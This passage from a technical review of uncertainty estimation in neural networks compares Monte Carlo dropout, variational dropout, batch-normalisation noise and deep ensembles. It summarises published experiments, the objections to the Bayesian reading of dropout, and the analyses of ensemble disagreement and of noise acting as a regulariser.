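Gal and Ghahramani's main contribution was a theory of what this spread means. A Bayesian treatment of a network keeps every possible setting of the weights and gives each a probability, the posterior, which depends on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Predictions average over the posterior. Computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network, so variational inference chooses a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts it to minimise

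E[−ln p(data|w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ prior), with w drawn from q

This has the same form as the VIB loss, except that q is a single distribution over weights for the whole dataset rather than a separate distribution over codes for each input.

Gal and Ghahramani chose q to be a distribution in which the weights leading out of each unit are either at their learned values or all zero. Dropout training computes an unbiased estimate of the first term by drawing one random selection of units per example. The second term can be approximated by a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay. Ordinary dropout training would therefore already be variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani claimed that this holds for any depth and any activation function, and that the model being approximated is a deep Gaussian process, which puts probabilities directly on functions. If so, the spread between runs reflects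 epistemic uncertainty.

They compared the method with two other approximations to Bayesian networks on ten regression datasets, using networks that mostly had 50 hidden units. Monte Carlo dropout had the best log-likelihood (the negative of log loss) on all ten. Its root-mean-square error was lowest on seven, tied on two and second on the yacht dataset. The table compares it with the stronger competitor, probabilistic backpropagation, on five of the datasets.

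| Dataset | Examples | Error, competitor | Error, dropout | Log-likelihood, competitor | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Song release year | 515,345 | 8.88 | 8.85 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

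These results are less informative about ensembles than they look. The dropout rates were only 0.05 and 0.005, and at 0.005 a layer of 50 units loses no units in 78% of runs. Without dropout, the error on Boston housing rose to 3.07 and the log-likelihood fell to −2.59, so even this little noise helped. But that comparison removed the noise from both training and testing, so it doesn't show in which of them the noise mattered.

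Gal and Ghahramani also tuned the constant 1/τ on held-out data, so a good log-likelihood could come mostly from choosing one sensible variance for every input, much as temperature scaling can account for a classifier's good calibration. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, tested for this on eight of the same datasets. On their scale, 0 is the log-likelihood with the best constant variance and 100 is the log-likelihood with the ideal variance for each test point, chosen with hindsight. Monte Carlo dropout scored between 3 and 11 on five datasets and below zero on the other three. No method could reach 100 in practice, but the input-to-input changes in predicted variance added little.

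### From noisy weights to noisy units

Dropout switches whole units on and off. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, made the link between weights and units exact for a smoother kind of noise. Before applying its activation function, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, b = Σ aᵢwᵢ, known as its pre-activation. Suppose each weight wᵢ has an independent normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Multiplying a normal variable by aᵢ multiplies its mean by aᵢ and its variance by aᵢ², and a sum of independent normal variables is normal, with the means and variances added. Therefore

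b ~ N(Σ aᵢμᵢ, Σ aᵢ²σᵢ²)

For example, a unit might have two inputs, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The first weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the second has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.4. The pre-activation b has mean 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 and variance 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. For this input, drawing the two weights at random and computing b gives the same distribution as adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 directly to the unit.

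Kingma and colleagues used the result to speed up training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 pre-activations, so drawing the pre-activations takes a thousandth as many random numbers. One pass through the training data took 7.4 seconds this way, compared with 1,635 seconds when they drew separate weights for every example.

The match holds for one input at a time. For a second input, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, the same unit's pre-activation has mean −1.5 and variance 0.65. If both inputs go through the same randomly drawn weights, their pre-activations have a covariance of 3 × 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.35 and a correlation of 0.87. If the noise is instead added directly to the unit, with a fresh draw for each input, the correlation is zero. Each member of a deep ensemble is a single function applied to every input. Keeping one dropout mask for all inputs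 also gives such a function, but drawing fresh unit noise for each input doesn't. This difference doesn't affect averaged predictions for single inputs, but it can change joint predictions, which assign probabilities to the labels of several inputs together.

The same reasoning applies to the bottleneck. A sampled code is the encoder's mean plus a random shift δ. If the decoder's first layer multiplies the code by a matrix V and adds biases c, the shift has the same effect as changing the biases to c + Vδ. Sampling a code is therefore equivalent to passing the mean through a decoder with different biases. But the distribution of δ depends on the input, so every input has its own collection of decoders. A Bayesian posterior over weights is one distribution that applies to all inputs, so the VIB noise can't be a sample from such a posterior.

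Normally distributed noise can closely approximate dropout. If the dropout rate is p and the surviving units are scaled up to compensate, each unit's value is multiplied by noise with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p). Replacing this with normal noise of the same mean and variance is equivalent, for any one receiving unit, to giving each weight θ a normal distribution with variance αθ². Kingma and colleagues learned α during training, separately for each layer, unit or weight if desired, and called this method variational dropout. On handwritten digits, it classified at least as well as dropout with fixed rates, and smaller networks learned much lower rates. They did not test calibration.

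### Batch normalisation as a noise source

Many image networks contain no dropout but use batch normalisation, which subtracts a unit's mean from its value and divides the result by the unit's standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from a mini-batch, the small random group of examples used in the current training step. A unit with value 3 becomes 1.0 if the mini-batch has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, but 1.6 if it has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.5. The other examples in the mini-batch therefore act as noise, equivalent to a random scale and bias for each unit. At test time, the network normally uses fixed averages of these statistics, which removes the noise.

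Teye and colleagues kept batch normalization's noise when making predictions by drawing a fresh mini-batch of training examples for every run. They gave the procedure a Bayesian interpretation like that of dropout, though they needed several simplifying assumptions to match it to weight decay. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary network's log loss was 0.32. One noisy run was worse, at 0.36, but averaging two runs matched the ordinary network, and averaging 32 lowered the loss to 0.28. Averaging therefore gave a clear gain without any change to the network, but they did not compare it with temperature scaling.

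Processing a whole mini-batch for every run takes a lot of computation. Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, avoided this by fitting simple distributions to the mini-batch means and standard deviations and drawing from those. They compared their method's log loss with that of ensembles of six networks, on digits and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

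| Network and data | Batch noise alone | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Deep ensemble with batch noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| VGG-11, photographs | 0.302 | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 0.255 | not tested | 0.138 | 0.110 |

Batch noise was a poor substitute for an ensemble, but adding it to one helped. Atanov and colleagues tried both dropout and an ensemble on two networks. On one of them, dropout scored better despite a slightly higher error rate (5.3% against 5.2%), which suggests that its advantage was in how confident its predictions were. Temperature scaling might have removed that advantage.

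### How the noise sources differ

| Noise | Where it enters | What sets its size | How it depends on the input | What each sample reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | The code layer | Training, given β | The encoder computes a spread for each input | The decoder |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Any chosen layers | Usually the user | Through the size of the activations | Everything after the first dropout layer |
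| Normal noise on weights | Any chosen layers | Training or the user | Through the size of the activations | Everything after the first noisy layer |
| Batch normalisation | Every normalisation layer | The mini-batch size and the training data | Through the unit's value | Nearly the whole network |

Of these methods, the VIB needs the least computation per sample and is the only one in which the network computes the size of the noise separately for each input. Dropout uses the same rate for an easy image and a strange one, though its effect on the output still varies, because switching off a strongly active unit changes the output more than switching off a weakly active one.

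The user usually sets the dropout rate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out that the variational fit does not adjust it. According to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), people often set it to 0.5 or search a grid of values, though a variant called Concrete Dropout learns it by replacing the on-off switch with a continuous approximation. In a grid search in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the chosen rate was 12.5%. At that rate α is 0.14, compared with 1 at a rate of 0.5, so the noise variance for the same weights is about one-seventh as large, and a rate chosen for accuracy may not give the right amount of disagreement among predictions.

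Training can partly compensate for differences in dropout rate, because the weights adapt to the noise. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and by the end of training the networks' uncertainty estimates were almost indistinguishable.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

The first formal objection concerned variational dropout, which Kingma and colleagues had justified with a prior whose density at weight w is proportional to 1/|w|. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, observed that the area under this density near zero is infinite. Data rarely rule out a weight of exactly zero, so the area under the posterior is usually infinite too, and the posterior doesn't define probabilities. The method may still predict well, but as a form of penalised fitting. The objection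 doesn't apply to Monte Carlo dropout, because its prior is a normal distribution.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, describe a problem with treating dropout as variational inference. Dropout's approximate posterior puts all its probability on a finite set of exact weight settings, while a normal prior gives any exact setting a probability of zero. The KL divergence between two such distributions is undefined, so strictly speaking variational inference has nothing to minimise. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested replacing each exact setting with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal had also tried restricting the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both changes lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows without bound, and that the gradients of this objective match those of the original dropout objective.

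Ghahramani co-wrote both the original theory and the repair, so the repair is probably the closest thing to a reply from the theory's defenders. It preserves the training procedure but weakens the claim about what that procedure approximates. The repaired objective is not a true divergence, and Hron and colleagues left open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is not Bayesian. They fitted a curve with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves, none of them the true one, so the true model had zero probability. A deep ensemble of five networks also consists of just five exact weight settings, so that part of the objection applies to ensembles too.

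A more specific complaint is that dropout learns only one set of weights, and every other set is a copy with some entries set to zero, whatever the data. In the example, the true posterior had one peak, while dropout's had 1,024. The user also chooses the dropout probabilities, which do not depend on the data. If the dropout rate is zero, the predictions have no spread, however uncertain they should be.

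Other researchers still defend or assume the Bayesian interpretation. The review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with dropout and weight decay as proper variational inference that needs no extra computation, and cites a galaxy classifier whose calibration was much better, though still imperfect, with Monte Carlo dropout. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* also presents Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to Bayesian prediction. But a network can be well calibrated on familiar inputs even if the spread of its predictions doesn't resemble a posterior.

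A more direct test is whether the spread grows where data are missing. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, the spread far beyond the end of the record grew for networks of rectified linear units but stayed bounded for networks with the saturating tanh function. The formula for noisy weights suggests that this happens because the noise in a pre-activation grows with the squared inputs to the unit, and the outputs of rectified linear units can keep growing outside the data. But activations need not be large in a gap in the middle of the data, so this mechanism may not increase the spread there.

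Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout on data with a gap. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving out a stretch in the middle, and fitted a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The spread of the network's predictions stayed about the same everywhere, whereas a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network fitted by sampling both became less certain in the gap. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network's predictions inside an unsampled hole were badly wrong, with no increase in spread. These are small problems with one main dropout rate, so dropout may do better elsewhere, but a good approximation to the posterior should succeed on them. When the researchers combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, the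 uncertainty did grow in the gap. Combining networks without dropout matched the Bayesian results even more closely.

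## The case for separately trained networks

Separate training seems to improve uncertainty estimates in a way that noise alone does not. In the gap experiment by Djupskås and colleagues, a dropout network did not become less certain where data were missing, but a combination of dropout networks with different starting weights did. Defenders of deep ensembles explain such results by arguing that noisy runs of one network share almost everything that training produced, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

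### How correlation limits an average

Suppose someone repeated a whole project many times, each time collecting a new training set of the same kind and training again. The prediction for a given input would vary, with some variance σ². Now average M predictions that each have this variance, with correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of their sum is M variances of σ² plus M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives

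variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) credits Hastie and colleagues with using this formula to explain why a forest of decision trees should be diverse as well as large. Adding predictions shrinks only the second term.

If 100 noisy predictions from one network have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average has 0.8 + 0.2/100, or 0.802, of the variance of a single prediction. For five separately trained networks with a correlation of 0.3, the fraction is 0.3 + 0.7/5, or 0.44. Even two such networks reduce it to 0.65, while no number of noisy predictions could bring it below 0.8. These correlations are illustrative, but noisy predictions should be more correlated than those of separate networks because they share the starting weights and the whole course of training as well as the training data, whereas separate networks share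 only the data.

Correlation also makes the spread misleading. The expected variance among the M predictions is (1 − ρ)σ², which would be only 0.2σ² for the noisy samples and 0.7σ² for the five networks. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

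The formula alone can't show which method leaves less variance, because it assumes that σ² is the same for both. In simulations of random forests, *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) found that adding randomness reduced the variance of individual trees when the data were noisy and tended to increase it when they were clean. Noise inside a neural network could also change σ². If training with noise halved it, averaging the 100 noisy samples would leave 0.401 of an ordinary network's variance, slightly less than averaging the five ordinary networks would. Most of that reduction would come from training with noise, since a single noisy run would already have only half the variance.

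### Modes and the functions they contain

A network's loss, as a function of its weights, has many low regions, called modes or basins. Networks with different starting weights usually end up in different ones. The loss rises sharply on a straight line between the weights of two such networks. Researchers have found curved paths along which the loss stays low, but moving along them changes the network's predictions without changing its accuracy.

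Two modes can represent different ways of solving the same problem. Suppose every boat in a training set is on water. One network might learn to recognise boats mainly by the hull and another mainly by the water, and both would do well on similar photographs. They would disagree about a boat on a trailer, which is a useful warning that the prediction is uncertain. Noise in the first network's hidden units changes how strongly it responds to the hull, but is unlikely to make it recognise boats mainly by the water instead.

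Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether sampling networks around one trained solution gives as much variety as training new ones. Lakshminarayanan had helped introduce deep ensembles. The team trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To compare two networks, they measured the angle between their weight vectors and the share of test images they classified differently.

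Snapshots from one training run had similar weight vectors and made similar predictions. Networks with different starting weights had almost perpendicular weight vectors, and their predictions differed on many more images. The random order of the training examples also contributed to these differences, but less than the starting weights.

Fort and colleagues then sampled around a finished solution in four ways. They applied dropout at randomly chosen rates, stepped away from the solution in random directions, and drew weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the samples stayed close to the run they came from and did not reach the areas other runs occupied.

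### The diversity–accuracy plane

Raw disagreement between networks is a poor measure of useful diversity, because damaging a network is enough to make it disagree with others. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted diversity against accuracy. They compared a second network with a trained reference network, and defined the second network's diversity as the share of images on which the two predicted different classes, divided by the second network's error rate.

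They also worked out two idealised limits on how often a second network disagrees with a reference network. At the lower limit, the second network is a copy of the reference with some predicted labels changed at random. At the upper limit, the two networks make their mistakes independently. With ten classes and a reference accuracy of 90%, a copy with enough labels changed to lower its accuracy to 80% differs from the reference on only 11% of images. A second network that makes its mistakes independently differs on 19% while matching the reference's 90% accuracy.

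Separately trained networks fell short of the upper limit but combined diversity and accuracy better than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage over those methods was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks. This counts against replacing an ensemble with noise inside one network, because training several networks takes the most compute in those cases.

Fort and colleagues also fed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured how much five predictions from each method differed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is proportional to the disagreement term in the entropy split.

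| Source of the five predictions | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution along five main directions of recent weight changes | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

Separate training gave about two and a half times as much divergence as the best alternative.

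This is strong evidence about noise added to a network after training, but weaker evidence about noise that a network learns to use during training. The dropout samples used randomly chosen rates, so many of them exposed the network to noise it had not trained with, which probably reduced its accuracy. Fort and colleagues also didn't test a variational information bottleneck.

### What combining the two gained

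If noise and separate training captured the same variety, adding noise to an ensemble would not help. Fort and colleagues compared the 71% network alone, an average over ten samples around it, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and an ensemble with ten samples around each member. They discarded samples with validation accuracy below 65%.

Separate training helped more than sampling, and combining them helped more than either alone. The same pattern held on artificially corrupted photographs and ImageNet. The two methods therefore complement each other, as Atanov and colleagues had found when they added batch noise to an ensemble. Sampling captures some of the variation within a mode that a handful of separate networks misses, but it doesn't replace the variation between modes that separate training provides.

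### Can one basin hold a good ensemble?

Fort and colleagues' results could mean that a single basin contains too little variety, or only that their sampling methods explored it badly. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tried to build the best possible ensemble inside one basin.

One test of whether several networks share a basin is to take random weighted averages of their weights and compare the accuracy of the resulting networks with the average accuracy of the originals. If all the networks lie in one basin, averaging their weights lowers accuracy only slightly. For an ordinary deep ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, averaging lowered accuracy by 72 percentage points, from 93% to about 21%.

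Their simplest good recipe, the constrained ensemble, relies on an earlier finding that the first part of training determines which basin of the loss landscape a network ends up in. They trained one network for 10 of its 110 passes through CIFAR-10, made five copies, and finished training each with the examples in a different order. Averaging the copies' weights then lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On the harder datasets, they copied the network after 40 of 190 passes and 30 of 130.

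They also built a distilled ensemble, which uses knowledge from other basins. After training an ordinary deep ensemble, they again started five copies from an early point in one network's training. Each copy learned partly from the correct labels but mostly by imitating the output probabilities of one deep ensemble member. The copies still ended up in or close to a single basin. The table shows test accuracy for a small residual network.

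| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, on average | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
| Constrained ensemble | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Distilled ensemble | 94.5% | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

Constrained ensembles achieved about 53% of the deep ensemble's improvement on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. Distilled ensembles came close to the deep ensemble on all three datasets and were about as robust to corrupted images. A gap remained with vision transformers, a different kind of image network. On Tiny ImageNet, the distilled ensemble was 42.3% accurate, compared with 44.1% for the deep ensemble.

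Lion and colleagues concluded that an ensemble can be accurate without its members leaving a single basin. However, part of their distilled ensemble's success came from better individual members. On CIFAR-100, its members averaged 75.3% accuracy and combining them added 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 points for the ordinary deep ensemble. A deep ensemble trained with the same imitation loss had members averaging 75.2%, and combining them added 3.2 points. Members in separate basins therefore complemented each other more, even at almost equal individual accuracy.

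According to Lion and colleagues, their results do not contradict those of Fort and colleagues, who began sampling from a fully trained solution and did not use distillation. Lion's results also do not offer a low-resource replacement for an ensemble, because the distilled version needs a complete deep ensemble first, and even the constrained version requires most of the training and all of the storage of five networks. If five copies that train separately for most of the run gain only a little over half as much as a deep ensemble, random noise around one finished solution seems unlikely to gain more. A network that learned its noise throughout training might do better, but this experiment did not include one.

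### A larger network in place of several

A more basic challenge to deep ensembles is that their advantages may come just from having more weights. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an ensemble offers anything that a single larger network with similar accuracy doesn't.

An ensemble's uncertainty can be split into the average uncertainty of its members and the variance between their predictions. One measure of a prediction's uncertainty is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability given to each class. If three networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.50. The members' average uncertainty accounts for 0.29 of this, and the variance between their predictions, summed over both classes, accounts for 0.21.

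As expected, ensemble members varied more on images from a different source than on familiar ones, but each member was also more uncertain about the unfamiliar images on average. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance between members was almost identical. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement therefore added little evidence that an image was unfamiliar. In a separate test, exact Bayesian inference gave extra variance on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar adjustment, so ensemble members don't behave like samples from a posterior.

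Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four residual networks with one wider network that performed equally well. For each image, they measured how much each improved on a single small network. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a new test set collected in the same way, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped on the same images.

Finally, they tested whether ensembles hold up better when the data change. Across more than 200 networks, performance on familiar images largely predicted performance on shifted ones. Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods that imitate an ensemble within one network all followed the same trend as single networks.

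The shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so these results are weaker evidence about wholly new kinds of object. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because it isn't always easy to find a single larger network that performs as well.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain mathematically why an ensemble might resemble a larger network. They studied random feature models, which are like networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while only the last layer trains. Each model had more hidden units than training examples, so it could fit the data exactly. Of all the exact fits, it used the one with the smallest weights.

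They proved that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. Disagreement therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, which in general is not how much it would change with more data. Under special assumptions, with normally distributed features, the variance is proportional to a proper Bayesian uncertainty. In experiments with features from rectified linear units, the two differed substantially.

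The theory leaves out much of what Fort and colleagues measured. In the theory, only the last layer is trained, which is a linear regression with one best solution for each set of hidden units, so the models can't learn different features or settle in different basins. But Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on 12,000 house-price records and found that ensembles had similar errors to single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

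These findings weaken the claim that deep ensembles have a special ability to measure what a model hasn't learned, but they do little to support internal noise as a replacement. A larger network's advantage comes from its additional weights, and running a small network repeatedly with noise doesn't add any. If ensembles work because of their capacity, the natural substitute is a larger network, with or without noise.

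### How disagreement collapses

If a wide network behaves like an ensemble of narrow ones, an ensemble of wide networks should behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch showed that, in that case, the disagreement among all the networks splits exactly into disagreement between groups and average disagreement within groups. Suppose four networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.368 nats. If the same networks are grouped so that each group contains one 0.9 and one 0.1, both groups predict 0.5 and the disagreement between them is zero.

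Kirsch proved that this happens to large groups in general. As a group grows, its average prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce. Because every group approaches the same average, disagreement between groups vanishes, while disagreement within each group remains. In a small regression problem with four data points, disagreement between groups fell as the groups grew, even far from the data, where uncertainty should be high. The same happened with groups of random forests, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

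The collapse can make the uncertainty estimate less useful. In Kirsch's experiment with 24 image networks, disagreement between larger groups was slightly worse at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside wide networks because each layer adds up contributions from many units. That would explain why widening the small networks trained on digits made them disagree less on images of clothing. The table also includes results for ordinary and ambiguous digits, and for an ensemble that Kirsch extracted from a single wide network.

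| Ensemble of ten | Disagreement, digits | Disagreement, ambiguous digits | Disagreement, clothing | AUROC from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of the base width | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| Networks 4 times wider | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| Networks 64 times wider | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 84.8% |
| Submodels of one network 64 times wider | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 82.7% |

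*AUROC is for separating digits from clothing.*

Dern and colleagues' formula for normally distributed features shows the same effect. The variance between members is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of hidden units and N the number of training examples. With 100 examples, widening each model from 200 units to 1,000 divides the variance by about nine, even though the training data is the same.

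### Recovering submodels from one network

Kirsch tested whether a wide network still contains the missing disagreement by searching for smaller networks inside one trained digit classifier, 64 times the base width. For each of ten submodels, an optimisation procedure chose which units to keep in each layer, without changing the weights. It rewarded choices that differed between submodels and penalised errors on the training data.

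The submodels disagreed on clothing about three-quarters as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width did. Averaging the submodels still gave 98.2% accuracy on digits, compared with 98.6% for the separately trained networks. One network can therefore contain many competent submodels that disagree.

The disagreement recovered from the submodels was less useful than its size suggests, detecting clothing with an AUROC of 82.7%, against 84.8% for the ensemble of wide networks. The submodels disagreed more than the separate networks on ordinary digits and less on clothing, so their disagreement distinguished the two less well. The entropy of the submodels' average prediction reached 83.8%, still below the 84.3% reached by the entropy of the original network's single prediction.

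For larger vision models, Kirsch used a simpler method. These models compute features for each region of an image and average them before making the final prediction. Leaving out most of that averaging gives a separate prediction for each region, up to 49 for the residual networks and 256 for the MaxViT transformer. Kirsch then tested whether disagreement among these predictions showed which ImageNet predictions to trust.

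For the residual networks, the finest division into regions generally ranked predictions better than the original network's entropy, but its calibration was worse. After temperature scaling, it ranked better only among the least uncertain predictions. For MaxViT, unweighted disagreement between regions was worse than entropy, though giving more weight to regions with higher scores helped. Regions may also disagree just because they show different things, such as a dog and grass, rather than because the model lacks knowledge. Kirsch says the experiments are consistent with averaging inside wide networks but don't prove that it causes the collapse.

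### Averaging inside a network and sampling noise

Kirsch calls the averaging inside a wide network "implicit ensembling", which is easy to confuse with the implicit ensemble from running a noisy network repeatedly. A wide network without noise combines the contributions of its units in a single run, which hides any disagreement between them, and it gives the same answer if run again. Noise sampled on each run makes the answer vary.

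Kirsch's procedure found hidden submodels by searching for selections of units that were both accurate and different from one another, and then used each selection for every input. Dropout picks units at random, so the success of this search is not evidence that dropout masks would produce the same submodels.

Averaging may even suppress the noise. If a unit averages n inputs with independent noise of equal size, the variance of that average is 1/n that of a single input. Widening a dropout network without changing its dropout rate could therefore reduce the spread of its predictions, just as widening reduces disagreement between separate networks. The effect is weaker in a bottleneck with a code of only a few numbers, because its decoder has few independent noise sources to average.

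### Ensemble disagreement as a yardstick

How much the members of a deep ensemble disagree depends on their width, so an ensemble doesn't establish how much a noisy network's samples should disagree.

Separate training doesn't guarantee much disagreement. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining information from each point and its neighbours. Separately trained graph neural networks made very similar predictions. On classification tasks, an ensemble of five assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct answers than a single network did, compared with a gain of about 20% in well-known image experiments. The ensembles gained about 5% on typical regression tasks and 14% on the best one. Vieira and colleagues link the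 similarity to the smoothing effect of combining information from neighbours. In such networks, a noise-based method could match a deep ensemble while improving only modestly on a single network.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed a case in which the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty is known. A hidden coin toss determines whether a label is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the data contain no information about the toss. Knowing the toss would reduce uncertainty about the label by 0.368 nats, so that is the correct amount. In an ideal ensemble, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1. But when networks train on many versions of this problem, with a new toss each time, every network learns to predict 0.5, because that minimizes log loss. In ensembles of eight, the disagreement that was supposed to show ignorance of the toss fell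 from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

That setting differs from ordinary deep ensembles, which train on one fixed dataset. Young analysed a closer case, linear models with more weights than training examples. In these models, the variance between ensemble members is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance on the same data. Real networks are not linear, but the result shows that disagreement can depend heavily on a setting unrelated to how much the model has learned.

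A deep ensemble is still a useful baseline for a noisy network, even though the disagreement among its members is a poor target to match. Researchers can compare the two by their log loss on new examples after temperature scaling, which is the idea behind the deep ensemble equivalent, or by how well they assign joint probabilities to the labels of several inputs. A noisy network can do well on these tests without reproducing the ensemble's disagreement, and spread that doesn't improve its predictions won't improve its score.

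## The case that the noise only reduces overfitting

A noisy network can have a better log loss than an ordinary one even if the spread of its samples carries no useful information. Noise during training makes it harder for a network to fit accidental details of its training examples and limits how confident the network can become. Sceptics of the implicit ensemble think this accounts for nearly all the benefit. If they are right, one can switch the noise off after training, run the network once per input, and lose very little.

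Some early results fit this view. When Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on news articles, it improved every network they tried, but by less than on their image and speech data. They suggested that overfitting was not a serious problem with more than 200,000 training articles. But a deep ensemble's advantage should also shrink as the data grow, so this pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

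### Noise as a penalty

In linear regression, dropout is exactly equivalent to a penalty on the weights. Suppose a model predicts a number as Σ wᵢxᵢ, and dropout at rate p sets each input to zero at random and scales up the surviving inputs to compensate. The prediction keeps the same mean but gains a variance of α Σ wᵢ²xᵢ², where α = p/(1 − p). The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so for each training example

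expected loss = (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + α Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Averaged over its noise, dropout in linear regression is a form of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Here the penalty is larger for weights on inputs with large values. Training with this formula has the same expected effect as dropout but requires no random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues suggested looking for similar formulas for deep networks.

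For a deep network, a Taylor expansion gives an approximate formula. Let h be the values of a hidden layer, and add independent normal noise εᵢ with mean zero and variance σ² to each. For small noise, the loss is

L(h + ε) ≈ L(h) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂L/∂hᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ

Averaging over the noise removes the first-order terms, because each εᵢ has mean zero, and the second-order terms with i ≠ j, because the noise values are independent. The average of εᵢ² is σ², which leaves

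average loss ≈ L(h) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂hᵢ²

The added term penalises curvature, so training favours weights for which the loss does not rise steeply when the hidden values move a little.

In a two-class classifier, the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability of either class. If we ignore the curvature of the score itself, the penalty is (σ²/2) × p(1 − p) × G, where G is the sum of the squared slopes of the score with respect to the hidden values. With σ = 0.5 and G = 4, the penalty is 0.125 for a probability of 0.5, 0.045 for 0.9 and 0.005 for 0.99. The penalty does not depend on the label. A network can reduce it by making the score less sensitive to the hidden values or by moving its predictions away from 0.5.

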